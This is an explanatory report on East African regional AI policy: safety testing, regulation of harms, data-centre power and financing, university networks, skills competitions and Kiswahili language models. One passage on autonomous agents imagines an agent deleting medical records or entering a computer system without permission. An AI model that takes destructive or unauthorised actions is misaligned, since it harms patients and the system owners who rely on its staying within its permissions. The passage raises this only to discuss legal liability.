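Kenya was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that began meeting in November 2024 to share methods for testing advanced AI. Membership gives Kenyan officials access to foreign expertise but does not provide a testing laboratory.

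A more recent project is in Eswatini, a southern African country outside the EAC. Its standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The partners want to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions.

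The centre is not ready to do this for East African governments. The testing laboratory is still a proposal, and the first task is to modernise the standards authority's own operations. Certification will depend on finding validated test methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. The partners plan a regional summit in July 2027.

They intend to use two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation and ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks. The standards are useful for checking whether a hospital has assigned responsibilities and keeps proper records, but they would not establish how often its tuberculosis model misses cases. To measure that, testers need local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that the developer has not seen.

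The EAC's planned Centre of Excellence would be a good place to build such test sets. A test set can be much smaller than the data needed to train a model, and all eight countries could use it. Regulators could then ask every supplier to take the same test, which would be cheaper and more informative than eight separate audits.

### Which harms does the region plan to address?

The organisers of the Kampala workshop listed bias, loss of privacy, job displacement and digital inequality as risks. Existing law covers some of these. Kenya's regulations, for instance, require organisations that make fully automated decisions to prevent errors, remove discriminatory effects and let people ask for human intervention.

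A bank could get around that protection by having an employee approve every decision its software recommends, then arguing that a human was involved. If the employee never disagrees with the software, the applicant is no better off. Regional rules could require reviewers to have enough time, information and authority to change the result.

Digital inequality can cause bias. CIPIT cites a survey in which 64.7 per cent of people in Nairobi used the internet, compared with 9.1 per cent in West Pokot, a county in north-western Kenya. A lender that trained a system on people's online activity would have much more data on people in Nairobi and might misjudge borrowers elsewhere. Privacy law would not prevent this, even if everyone had agreed to the use of their data.

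The Declaration deals most directly with dependence on foreign models, which ministers want to reduce through AI sovereignty. They have not said what would happen if a foreign supplier withdrew a model or changed its price. Either could disrupt a public service long before a local replacement was available.

The ethics panel also discussed deepfakes and misinformation, and called for public awareness and training. Both problems are relevant to elections, but none of the Declaration's 15 resolutions mentions elections or misinformation. Kenya's rule on election data covers only where organisations store it, so it would not stop someone from circulating a fake recording of a candidate.

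The Declaration also does not address state surveillance. National privacy laws offer limited protection because governments often exempt themselves. Kenya's Act exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest, although the basic principles on lawful processing, data quality and security still apply. A regional data-sharing agreement could make surveillance easier if police or intelligence agencies gained access to records from neighbouring countries. The agreement should therefore state which agencies may use shared data and for what purposes.

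The Declaration does not mention autonomous AI agents either, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, such as finding a supplier, placing an order and paying for it. An agent might carry out its instructions incorrectly and delete medical records, or enter a computer system without permission. Uganda's Computer Misuse Act prohibits unauthorised access and changes to data, but such laws work best when a person meant to do something wrong. It is harder to decide who should pay for damage that nobody intended.

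Panellists in Kigali debated whether that should be the developer, the organisation using the system or somebody else, but did not reach an answer. The East African Community reported that the chair of an October 2026 meeting on regional online trade listed gaps in regulation and consumer protection among the obstacles to that trade.

The unpublished strategy may cover these harms in more detail.

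### Who gets a say?

The EAC does not seem to have invited public comments on the strategy, which may be why civil-society groups do not appear to have published detailed responses to it.

Kenya has been more open with its draft National Data Governance Policy. The ministry used surveys, town hall meetings and interviews, then published the text and accepted comments until 5 June 2026. KICTANet, a Kenyan technology-policy network, encouraged people to respond. The EAC could hold a similar consultation in English, French and Kiswahili before it turns the strategy into rules.

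In Kigali, Teddy Nalubega, who runs the Ubuntu Centre for AI Governance and Innovation, asked for marginalised communities and a wider range of languages to be included in AI development. She also argued that evaluators should measure fairness and social effects as well as technical accuracy. Other participants asked for young people to have a role in writing policy. Officials could meet these demands without creating a new institution, but they would need to consult people before making important decisions.

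Two newer bodies might help, though governments do not have to take their advice. At a side event in Kigali, a regional telecommunications institute and the British High Commission set out to form an informal working group on AI governance, with a 12-month action plan. According to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, a new council will advise African governments on matters including public participation, data ownership and risks to democracy.

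People can also use existing law. The order against Meta and WhatsApp began with a complaint from Adlegal International, a company in Kampala, which shows that an outsider can prompt a regulator to act. Consultation would be better than waiting for complaints, because by then the harm may have occurred.

### Would early regulation slow useful adoption?

There is a serious case for waiting to regulate AI. Patients could die if a tuberculosis model reaches clinics two years late, and a regulator's statistics would not include those the model would have helped. Paperwork also burdens small companies more than large foreign ones, which can afford lawyers. Kenya's Senate committee raised a similar concern when it rejected the AI Bill. Tanzania's crop-disease tool reached tens of thousands of farmers without a national AI strategy.

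A detailed law could also be out of date by the time eight parliaments had passed it, as Julian Rweju feared for Uganda's policy.

The hospital group in the example already faces at least two sets of privacy rules, an uncertain approval process and a consent requirement it may be unable to meet, so common rules could make its project faster.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because contracts and national definitions will become harder to change, and a badly tested system could make people distrust better ones.

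The EAC should probably hold off on a comprehensive AI Act and start with a few narrower rules. An agreement on health data would be a good first step because it would remove an obstacle to useful research and give patients the same protection in each participating country. The EAC could then require basic testing for systems that diagnose patients or decide who gets public services, without adding duties for the farming forecasts and translation tools that make up much of the region's everyday AI.

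## Where would the computing power and the money come from?

Most of the region's new computing power will probably come from private companies building in Kenya. In the Kigali Declaration, ministers promised shared data centres and an AI fund, but no government or donor appears to have committed money to either. The EAC's own budget is far too small to build a large data centre, and several members are behind on their contributions.

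### What does the region have now?

Engineers usually measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW). East Africa's data centres had a combined live load of about 30 MW, according to a 2025 industry report cited in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). A single large AI site can need 100 MW or more.

| Partner State | Data centres in operation | National electricity supply | Large AI or cloud projects |
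|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 19 | About 3,000 MW; peak demand about 2,400 MW | Olkaria stalled; Tatu City under construction when last reported; Mombasa proposed |
| Tanzania | 11 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Uganda | 4 | Unconfirmed | Karuma planned |
| DR Congo | 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Rwanda | 3 | About 406 MW | Unconfirmed |
| Burundi | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Somalia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
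| South Sudan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The number of data centres is only a rough guide to AI capacity. They can range from a few rooms of servers to a large campus, and many have no processors suited to AI.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI processors in the region, but prices suggest that they are scarce across Africa. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a world average of $7.32. Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks these prices, blames limited supply and expensive energy. Running eight H100s continuously for a year would cost a university about $950,000 at the African price, or $513,000 at the world average. Only 5 per cent of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

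Electricity is a serious constraint, though Kenya is adding some. Two new geothermal plants at Menengai have started supplying 70 MW after nearly a decade of delays, according to Kamau's *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid*. The Rio Times' *Kenya’s Oldest Geothermal Plant Is Rebuilt* (2026) reports that the power company KenGen has also raised that plant's output from 45 to 63 MW. Together these projects add 88 MW, less than one 100 MW AI site would use. In Rwanda, such a site would take about a quarter of the national supply.

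The electricity supply also has to be reliable. The business site Khusoko reports that Kenyan customers had an average of 3.865 power cuts a month, above the regulator's target of 2.15. Data centres can run on batteries and generators during a power cut, but these add to the cost.

New power lines are expensive too. In October 2026, Uganda began building a 347-kilometre high-voltage line at Karuma, the site of a large hydropower plant. The Rio Times' *Uganda Starts Karuma Power Line on 22 Oct* (2026) puts the financing for the main contract at about $384 million, roughly three and a half times the EAC's annual budget.

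International internet links seem to be less of a problem. William Baraza, who runs a regional telecommunications institute, told the Kigali conference that seven submarine cables now reach Mombasa. Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi and South Sudan are landlocked, so their traffic must cross a neighbouring country to reach a cable. Steve Kisakye, of the firm Axum, said that some internet capacity goes unused while rural areas still lack connections.

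Figures for internet use are less clear. Baraza put it at 38–43 per cent, apparently for Africa as a whole, and said about 570 million people in East Africa were offline. That is more than the population of the EAC, so Baraza used either a much wider definition of East Africa or a wrong figure. The conference report by Sibomana and colleagues does not give internet use by country.

### What happened to the large projects?

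In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal area in Kenya's Rift Valley. They planned to provide Microsoft's cloud services to governments and businesses across East Africa. The site would have started at 100 MW and grown to 1,000 MW.

President Ruto blamed the electricity supply when the project stalled. He said that the data centre would need a third of Kenya's capacity and that running it would mean cutting power to half the country, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

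At its full 1,000 MW, the project would need about a third of Kenya's generating capacity, but the first stage would have needed only about 3 per cent. On paper, Kenya can generate 600 MW more than it uses at peak times. The real margin is smaller because some plants are always out of service. Even so, a power shortage does not fully explain why the first stage never began.

The companies and the government also disagreed about who should bear the financial risk. Microsoft wanted Kenya to guarantee annual payments for capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya data center stalls over disagreements on power capacity*. Sandy Okoth, of the investment agency Invest Kenya, said that G42 had wanted state guarantees for the full expansion and that these would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment".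 The Treasury did not approve the technology ministry's request for funding.

The Olkaria project may still be revived. In September 2026, Microsoft put a government-relations specialist in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) described Olkaria as the company's most stalled African project. Kenya has pursued cheaper off-peak electricity and rules that would let companies buy power privately and transmit it over state-owned lines. Both measures could also help smaller data centres.

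A more promising project is a 44 MW data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company Airtel Africa, began building it in September 2025 and planned to finish in 2026. At full load, it would use more electricity than the 2025 estimate for all of East Africa's data centres. There is no confirmation that it has opened.

In August 2026, the Greek company Amaco proposed a data centre in Mombasa that would generate its own power. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) gives the cost of the data centre as $1.5 billion. But *Greek's Amaco partners with US firm for planned Kenya data centre* (Wanzala) gives $1.5 billion as the cost of a power system that Amaco would build with the American company GE Vernova, so the total cost could be higher.

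A consortium also plans a 100 MW AI facility beside Uganda's Karuma hydropower plant. It hoped to start operating the facility in stages from late 2026, but whether operations have begun is unconfirmed.

### How would the hybrid model work?

Nobody has published a design for the mix of national and regional facilities that participants in Kigali preferred. In one plausible version, each country would keep its own servers for government records and everyday services, and all eight would share a larger group of AI processors for work that none could easily afford alone.

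The governments would first have to agree on a site. Kenya has the most data centres and good cable connections, but other governments may not want to depend on its laws and electricity. Several smaller sites might be easier to agree on. Stanislav Kazanov, an engineer at the software company Innowise, recommends placing modular data centres next to geothermal or solar plants, which would avoid waiting a decade for a better grid. But each site needs its own staff and security, and training one large model across several distant sites is harder.

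They would also need rules on who can use the processors. If access depended only on payment, the richest universities and companies would probably get most of the access. If each country received an equal share, some processors might sit idle while researchers elsewhere waited. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a minimum share for each country and let anyone apply for the rest.

A donor might pay for the building and the first chips, but electricity and replacement chips would need a permanent budget, because the power bill would come every month and the chips would have to be replaced within a few years.

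Finally, the data must be able to cross borders. This is difficult for patient records, but a shared centre could start with satellite images, weather data and published Kiswahili texts, which raise fewer privacy problems.

### Is it better to share a data centre or rent computing abroad?

Sylvance Okoth, the head of EASTECO, told Kampala Post that shared investment would reduce duplication, lower costs and make the region more competitive. His argument is most convincing for training AI models, because demand comes in bursts. A laboratory might need a hundred processors for one month and hardly any for the rest of the year. Eight national centres would each have idle periods, whereas a shared centre could offer its spare time to other users.

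A regional centre would also help researchers whose data cannot legally go overseas, if the EAC countries agree to share it with each other. The centre would give the region some protection if a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew a service. Paul Korir, of the Science for Africa Foundation, reported in Kigali that African research institutions were poorly prepared for scientific computing and depended heavily on outside systems.

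The main argument for renting abroad is cost. A university can rent processors for a month without paying for a building, and the supplier bears the risk that the chips become outdated. If the data can lawfully be sent abroad, the university may also pay little more than half the African price. A regional centre would not necessarily be cheaper, because it would face the same expensive energy and limited chip supply as other African providers.

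Europe's publicly funded computers might be another option. Barbara Barone, representing the European Union, said the EU's investments in supercomputers and "AI factories" were intended to support African partners as well as European ones. The conference report does not say how much computing time East Africans could get, or on what terms.

Many organisations will not need to train models. A hospital or farming service can run a finished model, which is called inference, often on chips that use much less electricity. Rees recommends that African developers concentrate on inference where they can.

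The EAC should therefore probably start by renting computing power. Its eight governments could negotiate a joint contract for their universities and public bodies, and build a small regional facility for data that has to stay in East Africa. Records of who used the rented computing power, and for what, would then show how much more the region needed to build.

### What is the Regional AI Technologies Fund?

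Eight months after ministers promised the fund in Kigali, it has no published size, host, contributors or start date.

In Kigali, EASTECO and its partners gave 16 small enterprises $10,000 each, but through a separate competition for women and young people. The EAC fund is also separate from the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which was proposed at a continental summit in Kigali a year earlier (Khoza, 2025).

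The regional fund may not pay for data centres even if it opens, because its stated purpose is research and commercialisation. Amine Idriss, of the African Union's development agency, proposed a separate trust fund for digital infrastructure, but ministers left it out of the Declaration.

The fund's blended finance is meant to make projects safe enough for private investors. Suppose a company wants to build a $50 million data centre, but investors think it is too risky. A public fund puts in $10 million and agrees to take the first losses, and private investors put in the other $40 million. If the project loses $8 million, the public fund bears the whole loss. Public bodies can also offer cheap loans or guarantees.

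A technology fund run by the Austrian firm Speedinvest shows a similar ratio in practice. Ecofin Agency's *EIB Anchors Speedinvest's $230 Million Fund for Africa and the Middle East* (2026) reports that the European Investment Bank's global arm committed €40 million towards a target of €200 million. But two of the other main investors, Mubadala and the Qatar Investment Authority, are state-owned, so the rest of the money is not all private. The fund also backs start-ups rather than data centres.

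Blended finance can leave the public with the losses while investors keep most of the profits. Okoth of Invest Kenya objected to the Olkaria guarantees for much the same reason. The problem is harder for a regional fund, because taxpayers in Burundi could lose money on a failed data centre in Kenya that they had rarely used.

The fund's aims are also in some tension. Nkurunziza reported that Uganda's science minister, Monica Musenero, said the fund would keep the cost of using AI tools from rising. Keeping prices low may require subsidies, while private investors will want a return. The fund could keep prices low and still offer a return if donors paid for the subsidies, but it would need to keep their money separate from its investments.

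### What money does the region already have?

The World Bank supports the Eastern Africa Regional Digital Integration Project, which partly overlaps with the AI plans. According to the East African Community, the project includes building an online regional market and exchanging, storing and processing data securely across borders.

However, the World Bank's "Eastern Africa" includes countries outside the EAC. Early Warning System's *Eastern Africa Regional Digital Integration Project*, a page on a site that tracks development-bank projects, lists Ethiopia, Somalia and South Sudan for the first phase. The World Bank's appraisal for the second phase, *Eastern Africa Regional Digital Integration Project SOP-II* (2023), proposed $110 million for Ethiopia and $20 million for Djibouti, neither of which belongs to the EAC.

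Only two Partner States are therefore on either list, and none of the second phase's $130 million was for them. The project's total, the amounts for Somalia and South Sudan, and the amount spent so far are unconfirmed.

The EAC's proposed budget for 2026/27 is about $110.9 million, according to its parliament, EALA. Partner States are supposed to provide 58 per cent and development partners the rest. EASTECO would receive $2.7 million for all its work, less than three times the annual cost of renting those eight H100 chips in Africa. IUCEA would receive $9.3 million.

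Much of the members' share may arrive late. By January 2026, Partner States had paid only about 38 per cent of their expected contributions and owed $89.4 million, according to Burundi Times' *Unpaid Contributions and Regional Rivalries Test EAC’s Commitment to Integration*. This debt is more than they are due to contribute in 2026/27. The EAC had already approved borrowing from its own institutions to keep operating.

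Three countries owe about four-fifths of the total. Burundi Times' *EALA to debate $110.8 Million EAC Budget in virtual special sitting* puts the debts at $27.7 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, $22.7 million for Burundi and $21.8 million for South Sudan. The heads of state approved a new formula for future contributions in March, but it does not settle these debts.

These debts would complicate decisions about who could use a shared data centre. Barring countries that had not paid might exclude researchers with few alternatives, but letting every country in might make those that did pay less willing to contribute.

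More than 40 EAC staff also lost their jobs in September 2025 because the organisation could not pay them, according to New Vision's *EAC ministers approve phased recruitment to strengthen community institutions* (2026). In August 2026, ministers lifted a freeze on recruitment and told the Secretariat to advertise 69 priority posts. It is unclear whether any of these posts are for AI.

EASTECO already struggles with smaller tasks. Sibomana and colleagues report that the editorial board of its science journal blamed understaffing for slow decisions on submitted papers. Managing an investment fund or a data-centre contract would require people with quite different skills, and probably higher salaries.

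### How far would the EAC's money go?

The EAC's 2025/26 budget included $6.9 million for strategic infrastructure and digitalisation across all eight countries, according to Burundi Times' *Understanding the EAC 2025/26 financial year budget breakdown*. The published cost of the Olkaria data centre gives a sense of how small that is:

- **Available per country:** $6.9 million ÷ 8 = about $860,000 a year.
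- **Cost per country:** $1 billion ÷ 8 = $125 million.
- **Time needed:** $125 million ÷ $860,000 = about 145 years.

Paying for the data centre would take the EAC's entire budget for nine years at the level proposed for 2026/27.

A shared research facility could be much smaller than Olkaria. If the $1 billion covered only the first 100 MW, which is unclear, each megawatt would cost about $10 million. At that rate, even a 1 MW facility would cost more than the whole annual budget for infrastructure and digitalisation.

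National governments have more money than the EAC, but they also have more to spend it on. Kenya, for example, has not fully worked out how to pay for its own AI strategy.

### What should the region pay for first?

According to the East African Business Council, its leader, Ahmed Farah, argued at the Digital Leaders Forum that governments should treat AI as economic infrastructure and use it to reduce losses such as leaking water, port delays and crops that spoil after harvest.

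According to Farah, an AI project that investors would support must solve a measurable problem, have a paying customer or a committed budget, operate under predictable rules, and be able to expand into several countries.

Suppose a city water company loses $5 million of treated water a year, and an AI system that finds leaks could save $1 million of it. The company would know the most it should pay for the system, and a lender could check the savings against meter readings. If water companies in other countries had similar pipes and sensors, the developer could sell the system to them too.

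A large regional data centre would not currently meet these conditions, because nobody has named its customers. Governments could help by committing to buy computing time, as Idriss recommended in Kigali. But they should first check that their ministries and universities would use it. Otherwise, they would take on the kind of risk that Kenya refused at Olkaria.

A weakness of Farah's approach is that it favours services that save or earn money. A health service in a language with few speakers might be very useful but never attract a paying customer, and its benefits would be harder to measure than a leak. Governments or donors would have to commit a budget for such a service, which Farah's second condition allows.

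The Council also represents companies that could win these contracts, so it has an interest in a larger role for business. Its conditions are still useful to governments, because they call for identifying a problem and a customer before building a data centre. A water company, for example, could rent a few processors and start looking for leaks long before eight governments agreed on where to build a data centre.

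## What is being done about skills, universities and Kiswahili?

The regional plan has made the most progress on skills. Germany has put €5 million into the EAC AI Alliance programme, six universities have agreed to lead AI education in their countries, and almost 4,000 people registered for a regional AI competition. In October 2026 ministers made four decisions about AI in education and language, but students are unlikely to have noticed any effects yet.

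### The EAC AI Alliance

Germany's development ministry commissioned the Alliance, and GIZ runs it with EASTECO and IUCEA. The Alliance builds on IUCEA and GIZ's earlier three-year digital skills project, which trained more than 4,000 young people and worked with about 100 universities, according to EAC Germany.

*Support for the implementation of the EAC Regional AI Alliance*, a tender notice from the German agency GIZ, lists three aims for the Alliance. The first is for universities in different countries to do AI research together. The second is for them to offer more practical AI courses, including microcredentials (short courses that each lead to a certificate). The third is a common framework for governing AI across the EAC.

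The €5 million comes to €625,000 per country, and it has to cover all three aims. GIZ hopes other funders will add to it. In August 2026 the Kenyan banking company Equity Group Holdings and Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology joined as partners, but neither has announced a funding amount.

The organisers formally launched the Alliance at the Kigali conference on 30 March 2026, but some of the work began earlier. GIZ hired a Nairobi company, Axum Earth Kenya, under a €641,600 contract starting on 1 December 2025, to help set up the university network, design courses and support regional AI policy. Axum may therefore have helped the EAC Secretariat and EASTECO develop the regional strategy, although GIZ does not mention the strategy in its notice of the contract.

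The contract runs until the end of 2027. GIZ has not published an end date for the Alliance as a whole. The regional strategy runs until 2031, so the EAC may need to find other funding for the strategy's second half.

It is also slightly unclear which countries the German money covers. GIZ's project page lists six, leaving out the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia, but the Alliance works in both. Students from all eight Partner States could enter its competition, and a Somali university has joined its network.

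### How did universities join the network?

The Regional AI Network is the Alliance's main project. Each Partner State is supposed to have one "node", a university that coordinates AI teaching and research in that country and works with the other nodes.

IUCEA opened the competition for nodes at the Kigali conference and gave universities until 15 May to apply, iAfrica reported. It promised the winners training, shared resources and opportunities to work together. More than 140 applications arrived for the eight places, according to Kabale University (2026), which won in Uganda. IUCEA announced the results in Nairobi on 29 July.

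| Partner State | Node | Known partners |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi | University of Burundi | Unconfirmed |
| Kenya | Dedan Kimathi University of Technology | Unconfirmed |
| Rwanda | University of Rwanda | African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, Carnegie Mellon University, Adventist University of Central Africa |
| Somalia | SIMAD University | Unconfirmed |
| Tanzania | University of Dodoma | Unconfirmed |
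| Uganda | Kabale University | Bishop Stuart University, Research and Education Network for Uganda |
| DR Congo | Not yet named | – |
| South Sudan | Not yet named | – |

University of Rwanda (2026) describes a network of eight nodes, but Kabale University lists only six and expects nodes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan to follow. Nobody has explained the delay. With so many applications, it seems likely that at least one university in the two countries applied, though the applicants there may not have met the standard.

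IUCEA does not appear to have published the scoring criteria. IUCEA (2026) said in its newsletter that it wanted universities that could do research across disciplines, teach courses relevant to industry and support common regional approaches. These aims leave a lot of room for judgement. In Uganda, the winning group does not include Makerere University, whose AI health lab is one of the better-known research groups in the region. The reason is unclear without published scores. Makerere may not have applied, or IUCEA may have wanted to build up universities outside the capital.

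Allowing joint bids is sensible because smaller institutions can take part without running a node themselves. The Rwandan group combines a large public university with a campus of Carnegie Mellon, an American university with a very strong record in computer science. The Ugandan group includes the organisation that connects the country's universities to the internet.

The network is also supposed to grow into an East African Centre of Excellence in AI Education and Research. According to the University of Rwanda, IUCEA's executive committee approved the centre and the 20th Sectoral Council on education and science endorsed it. This may be the centre that ministers promised in the Kigali Declaration, though with a narrower role.

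The ministers approved the network in October, three months after its launch. Neither Kabale nor the University of Rwanda gives a budget for its node or describes a joint course or research project that has started.

### What did ministers decide in October?

The Observer reported four decisions on AI in education and language from the October meeting in Kampala, along with the strategy's adoption.

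| Decision | Work before October | What has to happen before a student is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a basic AI module for all undergraduates | IUCEA sought comments on a draft in July | IUCEA writes a plan for introducing it; governments and universities adopt it; lecturers learn to teach it |
| Approve the university network | Six nodes named in July | Nodes find money and start joint courses or research |
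| Endorse three AI documents for teacher education | Experts drafted them in February | Teacher-training colleges adopt them and retrain their own staff |
| Order certification benchmarks for Kiswahili | The Alliance announced a certification mark in July | Experts write the tests; AI developers submit their models |

#### The undergraduate module

The module would teach the basics of AI to every undergraduate, including those in fields such as law or agriculture. IUCEA invited academics, companies, officials and civil-society groups to comment on the draft at a three-hour session on 15 July, according to its *Stakeholder engagement session for AI Foundation Module* (2026). IUCEA does not seem to have published the approved version, so the course's length and content are unconfirmed.

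The ministers told Partner States only to "consider" adding the module to degree programmes, so a government could comply by discussing the idea and then rejecting it. IUCEA must also write a framework for introducing the module, but The Observer gives no deadline.

Universities would then have to fit the module into degrees that are already full, and decide whether it is compulsory, whether it counts towards the final mark and who will teach it. Finding people to teach it is probably the hardest part, because a large university might have thousands of first-year students and only a handful of lecturers who know much about AI. IUCEA has run some introductory AI training for academic staff, but has not said how many people completed it.

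Universities can take years to carry out even firm instructions. The Council of Ministers had already directed them to charge students from other Partner States the same fees as local students, but in October the education ministers noted that some had not fully complied. The ministers asked IUCEA to investigate and report to the 23rd Sectoral Council, which would meet in early 2029 at the recent pace of meetings.

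Universities that like the module could probably adopt it sooner on their own. The six nodes are the obvious places to start, and a trial there would show how much teaching time and equipment the course needs.

#### The documents for teachers

The three documents for teacher education are a curriculum framework, an AI policy for training colleges and a code of conduct. They are meant to help colleges teach future teachers about AI and to set rules on matters such as privacy and academic honesty.

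Experts drafted them over five days in Entebbe, Uganda, in February 2026, with help from the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes distance education. The experts came from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, which IUCEA describes as the Commonwealth countries of the EAC. The other four Partner States therefore had no experts at the workshop, although they would be expected to use the results.

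The organisers planned to correct for this by consulting more widely. They scheduled an online validation workshop for 28 April, according to Commonwealth of Learning and IUCEA's *Virtual Workshop to Validate a Regional Curriculum Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept note whose cover date appears to be a misprint. The workshop was to last three hours, which is a short time for eight countries to go through three documents.

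Children will feel the effects later than university students, because teacher-training colleges first have to change their courses, and their trainees then have to graduate and find jobs. Courses for teachers who are already working would reach children sooner.

Many schools also lack reliable electricity, devices and internet access, as participants acknowledged at the Nairobi education conference in August. EAC Germany reports that they agreed to combine AI with cheaper methods such as radio, print and offline tools. Schools without electricity will need these methods more than an AI policy for some time.

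### The AI4EAC competition

AI4EAC is the Alliance's competition for students and other young people. The first edition offered about six months of online courses, webinars and practical training, and ended with contests on 28–29 March 2026. The competition platform Zindi ran it with IUCEA, EASTECO, GIZ, UNESCO and Japan's development agency. Cash prizes totalled $30,000.

Sibomana and colleagues give these figures:

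- 110 universities
- 3,852 registered participants
- 986 people in the final weekend
- 5,126 submissions

The same figures also appear for a separate contest for businesses run by women and young people, but they almost certainly belong only to AI4EAC. The report's executive summary gives them for AI4EAC, and before the final weekend Zindi published similar totals of 3,500 students and 100 universities. The business contest is unlikely to have drawn 110 universities, because it recognised 16 enterprises making things like fruit juice, sesame oil and biodegradable packaging, and only one of them had a clear use for AI.

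The number of universities in the first edition is still in doubt. When the Alliance launched the second edition, EAC-Germany's *EAC and Germany Launch 2nd Artificial Intelligence Innovation Challenge* (2026) reported that the first had 3,891 participants from 57 universities. The Technical University of Mombasa (TUM, 2026) counted "over 50" universities, academies and bootcamps. The higher figure may include every institution entrants named when registering, but the organisers have not explained the difference.

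About a quarter of those who registered reached the final weekend, and fewer may have competed seriously. Zindi's page for one of the four contests, where meganomaly (2026) posted *AI4EAC Challenge Certificate Reminder*, lists 206 people as having joined and 99 as active.

The number of submissions is also less impressive than it sounds, because entrants in this kind of contest can upload a set of predictions, have the platform score it, then improve their model and try again. If all 5,126 submissions came from the final weekend, each finalist made about five on average.

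The tasks were practical, however. In the two beginner contests, entrants predicted which customers would run short of cash and what health risks were linked to climate. In an intermediate contest, they matched people's skills to possible careers, and in the advanced one, they trained models to detect when bean plants were flowering.

Students at Carnegie Mellon's African campus took five of the 12 top-three places, and students at Kenyan universities took another five. The other two went to the Congo and Tanzania. The organisers also named a top entrant for every Partner State except South Sudan.

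These results fit a wider pattern of uneven progress between countries. Joachim Schmitt, of Germany's development ministry, said that Africa had attracted $1.25 billion in AI investment since 2019 and that 80 per cent of it had gone to four countries. Schmitt sees East Africa as similarly uneven, with some countries far ahead and others just starting.

The second edition began on 11 August 2026, with $50,000 in prizes. The organisers want to reach 20,000 people, about five times as many as registered for the first. New contests include one on detecting and responding to Ebola outbreaks, and Equity is supporting one on finance.

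The larger target is for people reached through AI training, so it could include someone who attends a single webinar. A better measure would be how many people finish a course and use what they learned. Some of the top performers in the first edition received internships, but the organisers have not said how many, or whether any entry became a working product.

### Why do AI systems handle the region's languages less well?

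A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of text. Developers can find far less text in Kiswahili than in English, and even less in Kinyarwanda. Most large models therefore learn mainly from non-African data and often struggle with African languages, as MIDAS's *AI for Connecting and Transforming Africa* (2026) notes.

Audace Niyonkuru of Digital Umuganda gave several other reasons in Kigali. Many African languages are mainly spoken, so a lot of what their speakers know never becomes text that a model can learn from. Some languages have no standard written form, so the same word can be spelled several ways, and a model may treat each spelling as a different word.

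Kiswahili grammar can add to the problem. The single word *ninakupenda* means "I love you" and contains the subject, tense, object and verb. AI systems break text into short pieces before processing it, and developers usually choose those pieces using data that is mostly English. A system may then split Kiswahili words in unhelpful places and need more pieces for a sentence than it would in English, which makes it slower and more expensive to use.

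These weaknesses could be dangerous in a clinic, where a model that misinterprets a patient's description of pain might give a nurse fluent but wrong advice.

It is difficult to say how large the gap is now, because the speakers in Kigali gave no accuracy scores for Kiswahili or Kinyarwanda in the published summaries of the two sessions on language data and young innovators. The best models have improved quickly, and Kiswahili has probably gained more than smaller languages because it has more speakers and more text.

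One paper at the conference did report a score, for sign language. Japhari Mbaru and two colleagues adapted CLIP, an existing model that links images with words, to recognise signs. They showed it one example of each of five signs, then had it identify which of the five appeared in a new clip. It was right 97.63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Choosing among five signs is much easier than following a conversation, but the result suggests that developers can do something useful for a language with very little data.

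#### What have data projects produced?

Digital Umuganda has built a dataset for developing AI in Kinyarwanda. Panellists in Kigali said that a lack of standardisation makes it hard to keep the data consistent or combine it with other collections. The dataset also does not capture all the ways people speak the language. Sibomana and colleagues do not record its size or how much it has improved any model.

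The most concrete recent product for Kiswahili is a glossary of AI terms, which Google and the EAC presented in Bujumbura in July 2026 during World Kiswahili Language Day celebrations. The glossary is useful because teachers need agreed words for things like "training data" before they teach AI in Kiswahili, but it is far too small to train a model.

Officials at the event argued that African countries must own the language data that developers use to train global models. Niyonkuru wants open datasets. These aims can conflict, because a foreign company can build a product with a completely open dataset and owe nothing to the people who recorded their voices. But if the owners restrict the dataset, local students and small companies may struggle to get access. One compromise would be a licence that is free for research and small businesses but that large companies pay for.

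Caroline Asiimwe, who heads the East African Kiswahili Commission, told a conference in Bujumbura that the language's future depended on collective commitment rather than outside investors, according to The Citizen's *EAC kiswahili commission opens debate on artificial intelligence's role in advancing Kiswahili*. But Google has helped produce the glossary, and Germany pays for the Alliance.

#### The Kiswahili Trust Mark

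The Alliance also announced a "Kiswahili Trust Mark" in Bujumbura. Independent assessors would certify AI models that use the language well, get technical terms right and avoid culturally harmful answers, according to Channel Africa's *EAC pushes to embed Kiswahili into AI systems*. In October, the ministers ordered "AI certification benchmarks for Kiswahili". They probably meant the tests for this mark, although the phrase could describe exams for people studying AI in Kiswahili.

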